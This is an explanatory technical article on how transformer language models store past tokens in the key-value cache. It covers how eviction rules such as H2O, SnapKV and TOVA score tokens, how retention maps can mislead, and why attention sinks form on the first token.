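# Which past tokens a language model keeps and attends to over long contexts

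## How attention reads past tokens and what the cache stores

A large language model writes text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word, though punctuation marks and line breaks usually count as tokens too. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a sampling rule picks one to add to the text before the next step. If the next token depends on a question the user typed fifty pages earlier, information from that question has to reach the current position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which carry this information through a mechanism called attention. Attention uses stored records of the earlier tokens, called the key-value (KV) cache.

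These records take up more memory as the text grows. Engineers therefore want to know which records a model will need again, and researchers who study how models work internally want to know which ones influenced a given answer. Both groups draw retention maps, which chart past tokens against generation steps. A map can show how strongly the model still attends to each token, how highly some rule scores the token for keeping, or whether the cache still holds it.

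### Layers, heads and the residual stream

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. In a standard layer, attention moves information between positions, then a small feed-forward network processes each position by itself. Both add their output to the vector at each position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel that each layer reads from and writes to. Whatever a layer writes stays there unless a later layer deletes it. After the last layer, the vector at the newest position is used to compute the probabilities for the next token.

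The attention part consists of many heads that work in parallel. Each head copies information out of the residual stream at some positions and adds it to the stream at another. Elhage and colleagues stress that a head determines which positions to read from separately from what information to copy from them. A map of attention weights shows only which positions the head reads from.

A model runs in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt in one parallel pass, in which each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Then, during decoding, it generates one new token per step.

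### One decoding step

At step $t$, a single head in one layer uses three matrices, fixed since training, to turn the residual stream at the newest position into three shorter vectors, the query $q_t$, the key $k_t$ and the value $v_t$. The head matches the query against the keys at this and earlier positions to determine how much to attend to each. Later positions will match their own queries against $k_t$, and $v_t$ holds the information they will receive when they attend to this position. The keys and values for all earlier positions already exist from earlier steps.

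The head takes the dot product of the query with every key and divides by $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of a key; the division stops the scores from growing with the size of the vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive shares that sum to 1, and the head adds up the values in those proportions. In a notation close to that of Kim and Park (2026), in *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*:

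$$s_{t,i}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt{d}},\qquad a_{t,i}=\frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}e^{s_{t,j}}},\qquad o_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}a_{t,i}\,v_i$$

Here $a_{t,i}$ is the attention weight that the head gives to position $i$ at step $t$. A last matrix, the output projection, stretches $o_t$ back to full length, and the head adds the result to the residual stream at the newest position. (Most current models also rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so a score reflects distance as well as content.)

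Suppose, for example, that the cache holds four tokens, including the newest, with scores of ln 6, ln 2, 0 and 0. The exponentials are 6, 2, 1 and 1, which sum to 10, so the weights are 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The head's output is $0.6v_1+0.2v_2+0.1v_3+0.1v_4$.

Attention weights are relative. If the cache also held a fifth token with score ln 10, the exponentials would sum to 20 and the other four weights would halve, even though nothing about those tokens had changed. A token may therefore fade on an attention map only because other tokens were added. The weights must also sum to 1 even when no past token is useful to the head, which is relevant to attention sinks, the positions (usually the first token) that draw heavy attention whatever their content. Each weight only multiplies a value vector, so if $v_1$ is close to zero, the first token contributes almost nothing despite its weight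 of 0.6.

### Why the cache exists and why it fills up

The next step needs the same keys and values, plus one new pair. Later text cannot change existing keys and values, because each position draws only on earlier ones, so the model computes each pair once and keeps it. According to *KV Cache Compression and Its Infra Problems* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), this makes the work per step grow in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. The model doesn't store queries, because it uses each one only in its own step. It doesn't cache attention weights either, but computes a new set at every step, so anyone who wants a map of them has to record them separately.

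The price is memory. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) gives the size in bytes as

$$B = 2\,L\,n_{kv}\,d\,s\,w$$

for $L$ layers, $n_{kv}$ key-value heads per layer, keys and values of length $d$, $s$ tokens and $w$ bytes per number. The 2 stands for one key and one value. Llama-3-70B, a 2024 model from Meta, has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, with vectors of length 128 and two bytes per number. Each token then costs 327,680 bytes, about a third of a megabyte. A text of 128,000 tokens needs 42 GB and a million tokens need 328 GB, more than twice the 140 GB that the model's own weights occupy. Smaller set-ups hit the wall sooner. According to Mao and colleagues, the model Qwen3-32B, with its weights compressed to four bits, runs out of memory on a 24 GB graphics card after roughly 24,000 generated tokens, and reasoning models routinely write more than that on hard problems.

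Model designers have tried to reduce each factor in the formula. In many models, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which lowers $n_{kv}$. Newer designs also reduce the number of layers that store every token. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model in which 27 layers store only the latest 128 tokens and 5 layers store all of them, so a context of 256,000 tokens takes 5 GiB instead of 32 GiB. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that 24 of the 93 layers in Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 have a cache that grows with the context, while the other 69 compress the past into a state of fixed size. Those 69 layers keep no separate record of each token, so a retention map can't be drawn for them. In both designs, the cache for the full-context layers still grows with every token.

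### Eviction

Eviction keeps the cache within a limit by permanently deleting the keys and values of some past tokens. The cache budget $M$ is the largest number of tokens that may remain. *MomentKV* (2026) describes evicting either once, after prefill, or continuously during decoding, where the system drops the lowest-scoring entry whenever the cache exceeds its budget.

Bui, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Cache What Lasts*, write this as a small change to the attention formula. Let $r_{t,i}$ be 1 if the cache still holds token $i$ at step $t$, and 0 if not. Then

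$$o'_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}\frac{r_{t,i}\,e^{s_{t,i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{t}r_{t,j}\,e^{s_{t,j}}}\,v_i,\qquad r_{t+1,i}\le r_{t,i},\qquad \sum_{i=1}^{t}r_{t,i}\le M$$

The first inequality makes eviction risky because once $r$ falls to 0, it cannot return to 1. The second inequality sets the budget. In the four-token example, evicting the second token removes 2 from the sum of exponentials, and the remaining weights become 0.75, 0.125 and 0.125. The output changes because $v_2$ drops out and every remaining value gets a larger weight.

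An ideal policy would choose the $r$'s to keep $o'_t$ as close as possible to $o_t$. Bui and colleagues point out that solving this exactly at every step is impractical because the number of possible subsets grows too fast. The right choice also depends on future queries. *KVpop* (2026) notes that a token receiving little attention now may matter many steps later, and that a prominent one may soon become irrelevant. Many methods also set $r$ to zero or one separately for each layer and key-value head, so a token described as "dropped" may be gone from one head's cache and present in another's.

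### Stored, attended to, depended on

Three questions about a retention map are easy to confuse: whether the cache still holds a token, whether a head attends to it at a given step, and whether the output depends on it. The first can be answered yes or no by tracking what the cache holds. The second has a numerical answer for each head and step. The third is counterfactual, so answering it requires removing or changing something and checking whether the output changes.

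The only strict link between storage and attention is that a head cannot attend to an entry its cache no longer holds. The cache often holds entries that heads do not attend to. Basu (2026), in *Transactional Attention*, describes "dormant tokens", such as passwords and configuration values, which receive almost no attention until the model has to reproduce them. Ananthanarayanan, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2026), in *Understanding the Physics of Key-Value Cache Compression for LLMs through Attention Dynamics*, draw a similar distinction for compressed caches between information that the cache retains, information that attention can still reach and information that the model uses. They report a failure in which the relevant tokens survive compression but performance still falls, which they attribute to excessive agreement among heads.

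In *Pixel Decodability Is Not a Compression Signal*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the attention an image region receives predicts how much a model's answer depends on it, using two models that answer questions about text in photographs. They divided each image into 16 regions, blocked attention to one region's keys and values at a time, and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct answer fell. Across 72 held-out images, this drop had a correlation of only 0.11 to 0.12 with the attention the region received from the question. It had no reliable correlation with the amount of picture detail that a trained decoder could reconstruct from the region's cached entries.

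The figure for attention is low partly because the measure it is compared against is itself unreliable. The drops measured in the two models correlated at only 0.12, which Zhou and colleagues take as a rough ceiling for how well anything could correlate with them. Blocking one region at a time also misses information that several regions share. Blocking the whole image lowered the log-probability by 8.1 in one model and 9.9 in the other, far more than the small effects of single regions would suggest. The experiment is good evidence that attention carries some information about dependence, but weaker evidence about how much.

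### What a cached entry describes

A cached entry records a single token only in the first layer, where the key and value of a full stop, for example, depend only on the full stop and its position. As *InfoFlow KV* (2026) explains, each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream at that layer, and by the second layer the first layer's heads have already added information from earlier positions. An entry in the twentieth layer therefore describes a position in its context, and the token printed on the map's axis may be a poor label for what the entry contains.

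Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026) observed this mixing directly in *MEMENTO*. They trained models to reason in blocks, write a short summary after each block, and then delete the block's entries from the cache. In one test, they put a random five-digit passcode in a block. The text of the summaries had nothing to do with the passcode, yet a small network trained on the cached keys and values of the next summary recovered 65% of the digits in Qwen3-8B, where guessing gives 10%. The summary after that one was written after the block was deleted, so it could not attend to the block, but the digits could still be recovered from its entries with 27% accuracy. Nearly all of this indirect signal was in the deep layers, with accuracy of 10.8% at the fourth layer and 26.5% at the last.

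The models also use the information in such entries. When Kontonis and colleagues kept the text of the summaries but recomputed their keys and values without the blocks in context, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 50.8%. This is a large drop, but the test set had only 30 competition problems.

Deleting a token's entry from the cache does not remove the information that later entries already took from it. In *KVEraser*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) inserted a misleading passage into documents, let Qwen3-8B process the whole text, then removed the passage's entries and closed the gap. The model got 329 of 822 questions wrong, and in 51.1% of those failures, or about one in five of all questions, it answered from the deleted passage. Removing the passage's influence exactly requires recomputing everything after it.

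*Models Take Notes at Prefill* (Li, 2026) isolates the same effect in a single decision. The prompt contains a rule (cancel an order only if its status is pending) and a status. After prefill, Li replaced only the status's keys and values with those of a different status, and Llama-3.1-8B still decided by the original one. Recomputing the entries for the tokens after the status flipped the decision completely, and transplanting the entries at just eight well-chosen later positions achieved 74 to 79% of the flip in the three models tested. According to Li, the model had reached its decision during prefill and stored it in the entries of later tokens, disproportionately punctuation, line breaks and section breaks. However, the status's own entry accounted for about 14% of the decision in Mistral-7B, and when Qwen3-8B reasoned step by step before answering, it read the status again and changing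 that one entry was enough to flip the decision.

An output can therefore depend on a token in two ways. The decision in this experiment depends on the status having been in the prompt, but hardly depends on the status's entry still being in the cache. Only dependence on the cache entry matters for an eviction policy, while someone who wants to explain the decision usually cares about dependence on the prompt.

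When a model attends to a full stop, it may therefore be reading information about the text before it. In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to reconstruct the preceding text from a model's internal vectors at one token. This was easiest at punctuation marks and words like "the", and hardest at nouns. The result shows that the information is present at those tokens, but not that the model uses it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) gives more direct evidence of use, from interventions on text that expresses a preference. When no filler followed the preference phrase, altering the full stops changed the output 0.29 times as much as altering the phrases before them. With 22 irrelevant tokens in between, the ratio rose to 1.15, so at that distance the model relied on the full stops at least as much as on the phrases.

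Not every model stores a summary of a sentence on its full stop. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models on simple logic puzzles, replaced the internal vector at the first full stop with one from a different text, and asked about that other text. In GPT-2, the replacement vector carried the sentence's content, most strongly at layer 4. In a DeepSeek model, the answers matched the other text about 60% of the time at that layer and about 20% elsewhere. In Gemma, the swap had almost no effect. Li found conclusions stored on later tokens in Gemma-2-9B, so Gemma may keep the information on tokens other than the full stop. Heavy attention to a full stop may thus mean that a head is reading a summary of the preceding sentence, but this has to be tested for each model.

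## How a map of retained tokens is built from attention

The simplest retention map is a plot of one head's attention weights. Each row is a step, each column is a past token, and the cell in row $t$ and column $i$ shows the weight $a_{t,i}$, with darker cells for larger weights. The plot is a triangle because a head cannot attend to later positions. Each row sums to 1, but a column's total can range from almost zero to several hundred, depending on how many later steps attend to its token and how strongly.

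### Shapes in the matrix

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention*, plotted these triangles for the last layer of Qwen3-8B as it solved a logic puzzle. The task was to determine whether "Gary is red" follows from a set of numbered rules, and the model wrote down each intermediate conclusion. In one head, the conclusion "Gary is round" appears as a vertical line because many later tokens attend to it. Another head has short diagonal strokes where the model copies "Gary is round" into its list of known facts. Each copied word attends to its original, so the row and column advance together. In a third head, every token attends mostly to itself, which produces a line along the main diagonal. A head that attends to the last few dozen tokens would produce a wider band there.

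To sort heads automatically, Nguyen and colleagues mark every cell above a threshold and compute a diagonal score, the share of marked cells whose neighbour one row down and one column to the right is also marked. A similar score for vertical lines checks the cell directly below. The paper's printed formulas for vertical and horizontal lines are swapped under its own definition of rows and columns. The diagonal score ignores how far a line lies from the main diagonal, so self-attending heads and copying heads both score high, and telling them apart requires a separate check of the offset.

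*Why Attention Patterns Exist* (2026) traces the shapes to how little a head's queries change from one step to the next. Nearly identical queries match the same keys, which produces a vertical line. If the keys are also similar to one another, the score depends mainly on distance, because the model rotates queries and keys according to position. This produces a diagonal. The rotation can also produce several parallel diagonals at regular intervals. If one pair of vector components dominates the score and turns by $\omega$ radians per token, its rotation repeats every $2\pi/\omega$ tokens, or about every 63 tokens for $\omega=0.1$. A stripe 63 tokens back could therefore come entirely from the position encoding rather than from the text.

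Solid blocks form when many consecutive steps attend to an entire passage, such as a contract's payment terms while the model answers a question about payment. When the answer moves on to termination, the queries change and the block fades. It may reappear hundreds of rows further down if the answer returns to payment, so a faded block is poor evidence that the model won't attend to the passage again.

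### From a matrix to one score per token

For a text of 10,000 tokens, each head fills about 50 million cells of its attention matrix, so most maps reduce each column to one number. Three rules from 2023 and 2024 shaped how researchers do this.

In *H2O*, Zhang, Sheng and colleagues (2023) added up each column of attention weights over all steps so far. They had found that in OPT, a family of models from Meta, over 95% of the weights in almost every layer were below 1% of the largest weight in their row. The column totals were also very uneven, with a few tokens having much larger totals than the rest. H2O keeps these "heavy hitters" along with the most recent tokens.

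*SnapKV* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) scores each prompt token once, at the end of prefill, by the attention it receives from a short window of tokens at the end of the prompt (16 in one test). Its code sums these attention weights, which gives the same ranking as an average because every scored token has the same number of terms. It then pools scores across neighbouring tokens. Without pooling, a model might keep only the country code of a phone number and make up the other digits.

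The third rule, TOVA, uses only the latest row of attention weights. Whenever the cache is full, it averages that row over the heads of a layer and drops the token with the lowest weight (Oren, Hassid and colleagues, 2024, *Transformers are Multi-State RNNs*).

These rules can disagree completely. Suppose one head gives the following weights to tokens A, B and C over four steps, with the remainder going to other tokens:

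| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Step 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Step 3 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Step 4 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Sum over all steps (H2O) | 1.30 | 1.20 | 0.65 |
| Average over the last two steps (as in SnapKV) | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Latest step only (TOVA) | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Token A ranks first by summed attention, token B by recent average attention, and token C by attention at the latest step. A map of "important tokens" therefore needs a label stating which rule was used.

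Oren and colleagues also mapped whether each token was still in the cache for a book passage, using the last layer of Llama-2-7B and a budget of 512 tokens. The map has a thick band of recent tokens along the diagonal, although TOVA reserves no places for them, and long vertical lines for some older tokens. Across 31 texts, recent tokens made up only 73 to 76% of those TOVA kept. With the 512-token budget, the average token lasted 481 steps, while possessive endings such as "'s" lasted 1,393, and Oren and colleagues do not establish why.

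As of 2026, all three rules serve mainly as baselines for newer methods. Kim and Park start with scores from recent attention, then apply a version of PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages. Each token passes part of its score to the tokens it attended to, and this step repeats a few times. A token that gets little attention from recent positions can still score well if those positions attend to a token that drew on it, which makes sense because cached entries carry information from earlier ones. With three quarters of the cache removed, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44.4 with this method on LongBench, a set of long-document tasks, compared with 40.8 under SnapKV and 39.6 under TOVA. It averaged 45.4 with the full cache.

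Kim and Park also multiply each token's score by the length of its value vector, because a large attention weight on a very short value vector changes the output little. Other current methods score tokens from their keys without using attention weights, or train a small component to predict which tokens to keep.

### The bias of the running sum

A column total depends on how long the column is. Suppose a head spreads its attention evenly, so that each of the $t$ tokens present at step $t$ gets a weight of $1/t$. After $T$ steps, token $i$ has a total of

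$$S_i=\sum_{t=i}^{T}\frac{1}{t}$$

With $T=1000$, the total is about 7.49 for token 1 and 0.69 for token 501. Token 1 appears almost eleven times as important, although the head weights all tokens equally. Token 1 has been present for twice as many steps, and in the early steps it shared attention with few other tokens. The first ten steps alone contribute 2.93 of its 7.49.

Dividing each total by the number of steps corrects only for the length of the column. The averages, 0.00749 and 0.00139, still differ by a factor of 5.4. Multiplying each weight by $t$ before averaging also corrects for competition, because it compares the weight with an even share of $1/t$. Both tokens in the example then average exactly 1.

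Real heads rarely spread attention evenly, and for some of them, dividing a token's total attention by the number of steps it has been present overcorrects and favours newer tokens. In *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) analyse a head whose attention falls off exponentially with distance. If it falls by about 1% per token, a token present for 1,000 steps accumulates only 1.6 times as much attention as one present for 100. After division, the newer token's score is 6.3 times higher. They report the same failure in retrieval tests, where division filled the cache with tokens that were merely recent.

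The bias greatly lowers performance. Zhang and colleagues tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on LongBench, with a cache that held only 5% of the prompt. Choosing tokens by their raw attention totals gave an average score of 7.2, and dividing the totals by the number of steps raised it to 25.8. When they also restricted the calculation to queries near the end of the prompt, the score reached 33.2, close to the full cache's 35.6. Attention therefore seemed a poor guide mostly because of how the totals were computed. The gain from dividing ranged from about 10 points in Qwen3-8B to 25 in Mistral-7B.

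The bias appears on a map as a dark left edge. Attention sinks also appear there, so a plot of column totals cannot separate the two effects. The individual rows show the difference, because a sink still gets far more than an even share of attention at late steps.

### What averages over heads and layers hide

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so a text produces 1,024 triangles of attention weights. Most published maps average them, which can hide the heads that matter most for a particular answer. Suppose one head in a layer gives a weight of 0.6 to a password the model is about to repeat, the other 31 give it nothing, and all 32 give 0.05 to a line break. The password's average is about 0.019 and the line break's is 0.05. The map therefore shows the line break as more important, even though the head that retrieves the password gives the password 12 times as much weight.

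Zhang and colleagues generalise this example. If $r$ of $H$ heads carry the signal and all heads share the same background, summing over heads multiplies the contrast by $r/H$. If the background varies randomly between heads, it partly cancels and the factor is $r/\sqrt{H}$. To estimate $r$ for a real model, they measure the weight each head gives to the target, then divide the square of the summed weights by the sum of their squares. The result is 1 if only one head gives weight to the target and $H$ if all heads give it equal weight.

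Averaging can still be reasonable for eviction. In preliminary tests by Oren and colleagues, TOVA worked better with scores averaged over a layer's heads than with a separate choice for each head. Some averaging is also unavoidable when several query heads share one set of keys and values, because the cache can only keep or drop the shared entry. But explaining a particular answer requires looking at individual heads, or at least at the maximum over heads alongside the average.

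Representative heads are difficult to choose in advance. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Rigid to Dynamic*, measured the entropy of each head's attention, $-\sum_i a_{t,i}\ln a_{t,i}$, which is zero when all the weight falls on one token and grows as the weight spreads out. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the entropy of some heads stayed below 0.00001 throughout a text, while that of others fluctuated considerably. A head could switch groups from one text to another.

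Layers differ too. *DepthKV* (Dehghanighobadi and Fischer, 2026) applied H2O's rule to one layer at a time and left the others intact. Summary quality fell sharply for a few layers and hardly changed for others, and the sensitive layers varied with the model and the dataset. An equal-weighted average over layers ignores these differences. This may matter less than expected for choosing tokens. When Zhang and colleagues restricted their scores to the layers with the most attention, the LongBench average rose by only 0.2 points.

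### Whether past attention predicts future attention

The scoring rules all assume that tokens which have received attention will continue to receive it. Liu, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Scissorhands*, call this the persistence of importance hypothesis: only tokens with a substantial influence at some earlier step will have a significant influence at a later one. They counted a token as pivotal for step $t$ if its weight exceeded the even share $1/t$. They then cut each text in half and looked at the tokens of the first half. Let $P_1$ be those that were pivotal for at least one step in the first half, and $P_2$ those that were pivotal for at least one step in the second. The persistence ratio is

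$$\frac{|P_1\cap P_2|}{|P_2|}$$

In OPT models, the ratio was over 95% in most layers but lower in some later ones. Liu and colleagues found that $P_1$ was considerably smaller than the first half, so the ratio wasn't high simply because $P_1$ contained nearly every token.

This result shows that tokens ignored in the first half mostly remain ignored. It does not show that tokens with early attention keep it, which the name also suggests. If $P_1$ has 200 tokens and $P_2$ consists of 20 of them, the ratio is 100% even though the other 180 are missing from $P_2$. An eviction rule can therefore use this result to discard tokens outside $P_1$, but not to choose among the 200 in it.

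SnapKV tested the assumption on conversations with longer prompts, of over 3,000 tokens, and replies of over 512. The prompt tokens that received the most attention from the last 128 positions of the prompt largely matched those that received the most during the reply, and the match held across four successive windows of 128 generated tokens. However, Li and colleagues found that the selected tokens differed between instructions about the same document, so a map made for one question may be wrong for the next.

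The assumption is even less reliable for longer outputs. Xu and colleagues argue that attention shifts once the model starts generating, so their method selects which tokens to keep only after the first few output tokens. On LongBench, where answers are mostly short, their full system beat SnapKV by only 0.9 points on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.3 on Qwen2.5-7B.

The gap is much larger in mathematics, where a model may write tens of thousands of tokens. Mao and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B solved 40.8% of the problems in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with a full cache, but 20.0% when SnapKV limited the cache to 2,048 tokens. They argue that rotation makes older queries misleading, so only about the last 25 are informative, and that a fact that goes unused during one phase of the reasoning is gone when it is needed later. Their method, TriAttention, scores tokens from stable regularities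 in the model's queries and keys before rotation, without using attention weights. It reached 32.9% with the same budget, so well over half of SnapKV's loss came from which tokens it kept rather than from the cache's size.

Shijo and Yoshihama (2026), in *A Shared Future-Attention Direction in Key Space for KV Cache Eviction*, showed that keys alone predict a good part of future attention. For a single query, the reason is simple algebra. Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives

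$$\ln a_{t,i}=\frac{q_t\cdot k_i}{\sqrt d}-\ln Z_t$$

where $Z_t$ is the sum of exponentials at step $t$. That sum is the same for every token, so the query ranks all tokens by how far their keys point in its direction. Average attention over many future queries has no such exact formula, since each step has its own query and its own $Z_t$. Shijo and Yoshihama therefore fitted, for each text, the single direction that best predicted the logarithm of average attention over up to 128 future tokens.

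The fitted directions differed between texts mainly because each text ended at a different position and so had a different rotation. With that rotation undone, one shared component explained 86% of the variance among the directions in Llama-3.2-1B. One direction per layer and key-value head, computed once from 192 prose documents, could then score tokens in new texts. On LongBench examples not used in the fitting, the resulting ranking of tokens had an average correlation of 0.69 to 0.73 with the attention they later received, depending on the model.

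Much of the attention a token will get thus depends on the head's bias toward certain keys, which is the same for every text. Past attention is a useful guide partly because past and future queries share this bias. But the correlation varies widely around its average. One head in Qwen3-1.7B had a correlation of 0.87 on questions about meeting transcripts and 0.06 on trivia questions.

A fixed direction also cannot account for an unusual request. In one retrieval test with 70% of the cache removed, Qwen3-8B scored 0.4 out of 100 using predicted attention alone to choose which tokens to keep, 71.2 using the length of the value vectors, and 73.2 using both. In a test of finding the most common words in a text, predicted attention scored 92.6 and value length scored 82.0. On LongBench-V2, a harder set of 503 multiple-choice questions, the combined method got 32.4% right and TOVA got 30.2%. The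 difference is 11 questions, too few to show that either rule is better.

### Getting the weights out of a fast kernel

Software that runs a modern model normally doesn't produce an attention matrix that could be plotted. For a prompt of 32,000 tokens, one head's full matrix has about a billion entries and takes up 2 GB at two bytes per entry. The 32 heads of a single layer in Llama-3.1-8B would need 65 GB, and moving that much data in and out of the graphics card's main memory would be slow.

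FlashAttention, the standard attention kernel (a low-level program for the graphics card), computes attention in small tiles that fit into the chip's fast on-board memory. For each query, it keeps a running maximum of the scores, a running sum of their exponentials and a partial output. When the next tile of keys arrives, it updates the maximum, rescales the sum and the partial output to match, adds the new tile's contribution to both and discards the tile's scores. The final output is exact, but the kernel never writes the attention weights to main memory.

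The most direct solution is to switch to "eager" attention, which builds the full matrix. According to Mao and colleagues, H2O's reference code does this because a running sum requires the weights from every step. Eager attention works for texts of a few thousand tokens but soon becomes impractical for longer ones.

Recomputing only the rows of interest takes less compute. The cache already holds the keys, so this only requires saving the relevant queries, which are normally discarded, and redoing the softmax. SnapKV works this way. With 16 queries and 32,000 keys, each head needs about half a million weights, compared with half a billion for all the rows. Shijo and Yoshihama timed the extra work for Qwen3-8B on a prompt of 24,000 tokens, which took 1,494 milliseconds to process. SnapKV's scoring added 53 milliseconds and TOVA's added 25, while scoring from keys alone added about 16.

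A map of a whole generation needs one row of attention weights per head for every new token. With 30,000 tokens in the cache, the rows for all 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B take up about 61 MB per step, or over 600 GB for an answer of 10,000 tokens. An inspector has to reduce the data during generation, for example by saving only the largest weights in each row or by recording a few chosen heads. The inspector must choose how to do this before generation starts, when it may not yet be clear which heads matter.

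The alternative is to save the finished text and process it again in one parallel pass, recomputing only the rows of interest. Each position draws only on earlier ones, so the second pass gives the same attention weights as the original generation, apart from rounding. If the system evicted tokens during generation, the inspector has to repeat the evictions at the same steps. Otherwise, the second pass would show attention to tokens that the model could no longer access, and every later entry would differ from the one the model used.

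## Why so much attention goes to the first token

The first token receives the largest attention weight in 98% of heads in Llama and other widely used models, according to *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies. This token is usually either a special marker that opens every text or whatever word comes first, so its meaning can hardly explain the attention it gets.

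Attention to the first token is stronger in larger models. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the attention heads that give the first token an average weight above 0.8. In Meta's Llama 3.1 family, this was 46% of heads in the 8-billion-parameter model, 73% in the 70-billion model and 78% in the 405-billion model. MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable* describes earlier findings of a similar pattern in BERT, a Google model from 2018, whose heads attended heavily to separator markers and full stops.

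### The sliding-window experiment of 2023

The term "attention sink" comes from an attempt to run language models on endless text. A simple way to limit memory is a sliding window, in which the cache holds only the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this with Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens, using a window of 1,024 tokens. The model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between at each step, was 5,158, so it had practically stopped predicting the text. The failure began as soon as the first tokens left the window.

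Xiao and colleagues then kept the first four tokens permanently, along with the latest 1,020. Perplexity fell to 5.40, with a cache no larger than before. When they replaced those four tokens with line breaks, perplexity was 5.60. The model therefore depended on having tokens at the start of the text, but it hardly mattered which ones.

With a window of 2,048 tokens, losing the first token raised Falcon-7B's perplexity from 12.1 to 17.9 and MPT-7B's from 15 to 460. Permanently keeping that one token restored the perplexity of both models. Llama-2-7B needed about four initial tokens. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to its training texts being cut at arbitrary points, so that no single token reliably came first and the model learned to use several initial positions as sinks.

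The resulting method, StreamingLLM, keeps the first four tokens and a sliding window of the most recent ones. It numbers tokens by their place in the cache, so the distances between them never exceed those used in training. Several models ran stably on 4 million tokens this way. The method preserves fluency but not recall, because it evicts all tokens after the first four once they leave the window.

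### What a head does when it has nothing to fetch

Xiao and colleagues attribute the sink to softmax, which makes a head's attention weights sum to one even when no earlier token is relevant. The surplus goes to the first token because every later position can attend to it, which gives training the most opportunities to turn it into a sink. Softmax also explains why the sliding window failed. The first token supplied much of the sum in the denominator, so removing it sharply raised all the other weights.

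For instance, Barbero and colleagues found that one head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and to the start marker otherwise. In their example, the start marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The head therefore adds a large update to the residual stream after an apostrophe, but when it attends to the start marker (the sink), it adds almost nothing and is in effect switched off.

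A sink can only do this if its value vector is short. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove a bound. Suppose a head gives the sink $s$ a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V$. Then

$$\|v_s\|\le\frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

If the sink gets 95% of the weight and the head's output is at most 5% of $V$, the sink's value vector can be at most about 10.5% of $V$. The other tokens have too little weight to cancel a longer vector.

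If softmax creates the need for a sink, a model with another way to discard surplus weight shouldn't need one. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have such an alternative. According to MIT HAN Lab, each head has one extra learned number in its softmax. Writing it as $b$, the weights become

$$a_{t,i}=\frac{e^{s_{t,i}}}{e^{b}+\sum_{j=1}^{t}e^{s_{t,j}}}$$

When every score is far below $b$, all the weights are close to zero and the head attends to almost nothing.

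Xiao and colleagues had already tested related designs by training three small models from scratch. The first was trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text, and it reached a perplexity of 18.0 with only that token in its cache. A standard model needed two ordinary initial tokens to do about as well. The third model used the formula above with $b$ fixed at 0 and still relied on several initial tokens. Its perplexity was 19.9 when it kept one and 18.0 when it kept four. An alternative to the sink must therefore be flexible enough for the model to use, and with $b$ fixed at 0, a head can attend to nothing only by pushing every score well below zero.

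The training objective also affects how much attention the first token gets. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* compares two versions of a tiny model that had to find a value in a string of symbols. The version trained to predict every symbol put 31.6% of its attention on the first position, while the version trained to predict only the final answer put 4.9% there and retrieved the value about equally often. This fits the softmax account, because the second version was not penalized for poor output at the many positions with nothing useful to attend to. But both versions answered only about a third of the questions correctly, and repeating any value from the context would have scored 25%, so the result is weak evidence about models that retrieve well.

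### How the first token's key comes to match so many queries

A sink also needs a key that scores highly against queries of all kinds. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traces how Llama and Qwen models produce one. This key depends on massive activations, which are values in a few coordinates of the residual stream that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the rest.

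The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is always 1 and the attention layers apply the same fixed transformation to it in every text. This turns its vector toward a particular direction. An early feed-forward network then greatly amplifies any vector that points that way. In Llama-2-7B, it roughly squares the vector's component in that direction and multiplies the result by a very large number. In each of seven models, over 98% of the tokens in the vocabulary produced these extreme activations in first position, but rarely did so elsewhere.

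The residual stream then carries the extreme values through the middle layers. Each of those layers adds values 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the extreme values dominate until one or more layers near the end cancel them.

Before each attention layer, the model normalises the vector $h$ at every position. Leaving out a learned scaling, the formula is

$$\tilde h=\sqrt{D}\,\frac{h}{\|h\|}$$

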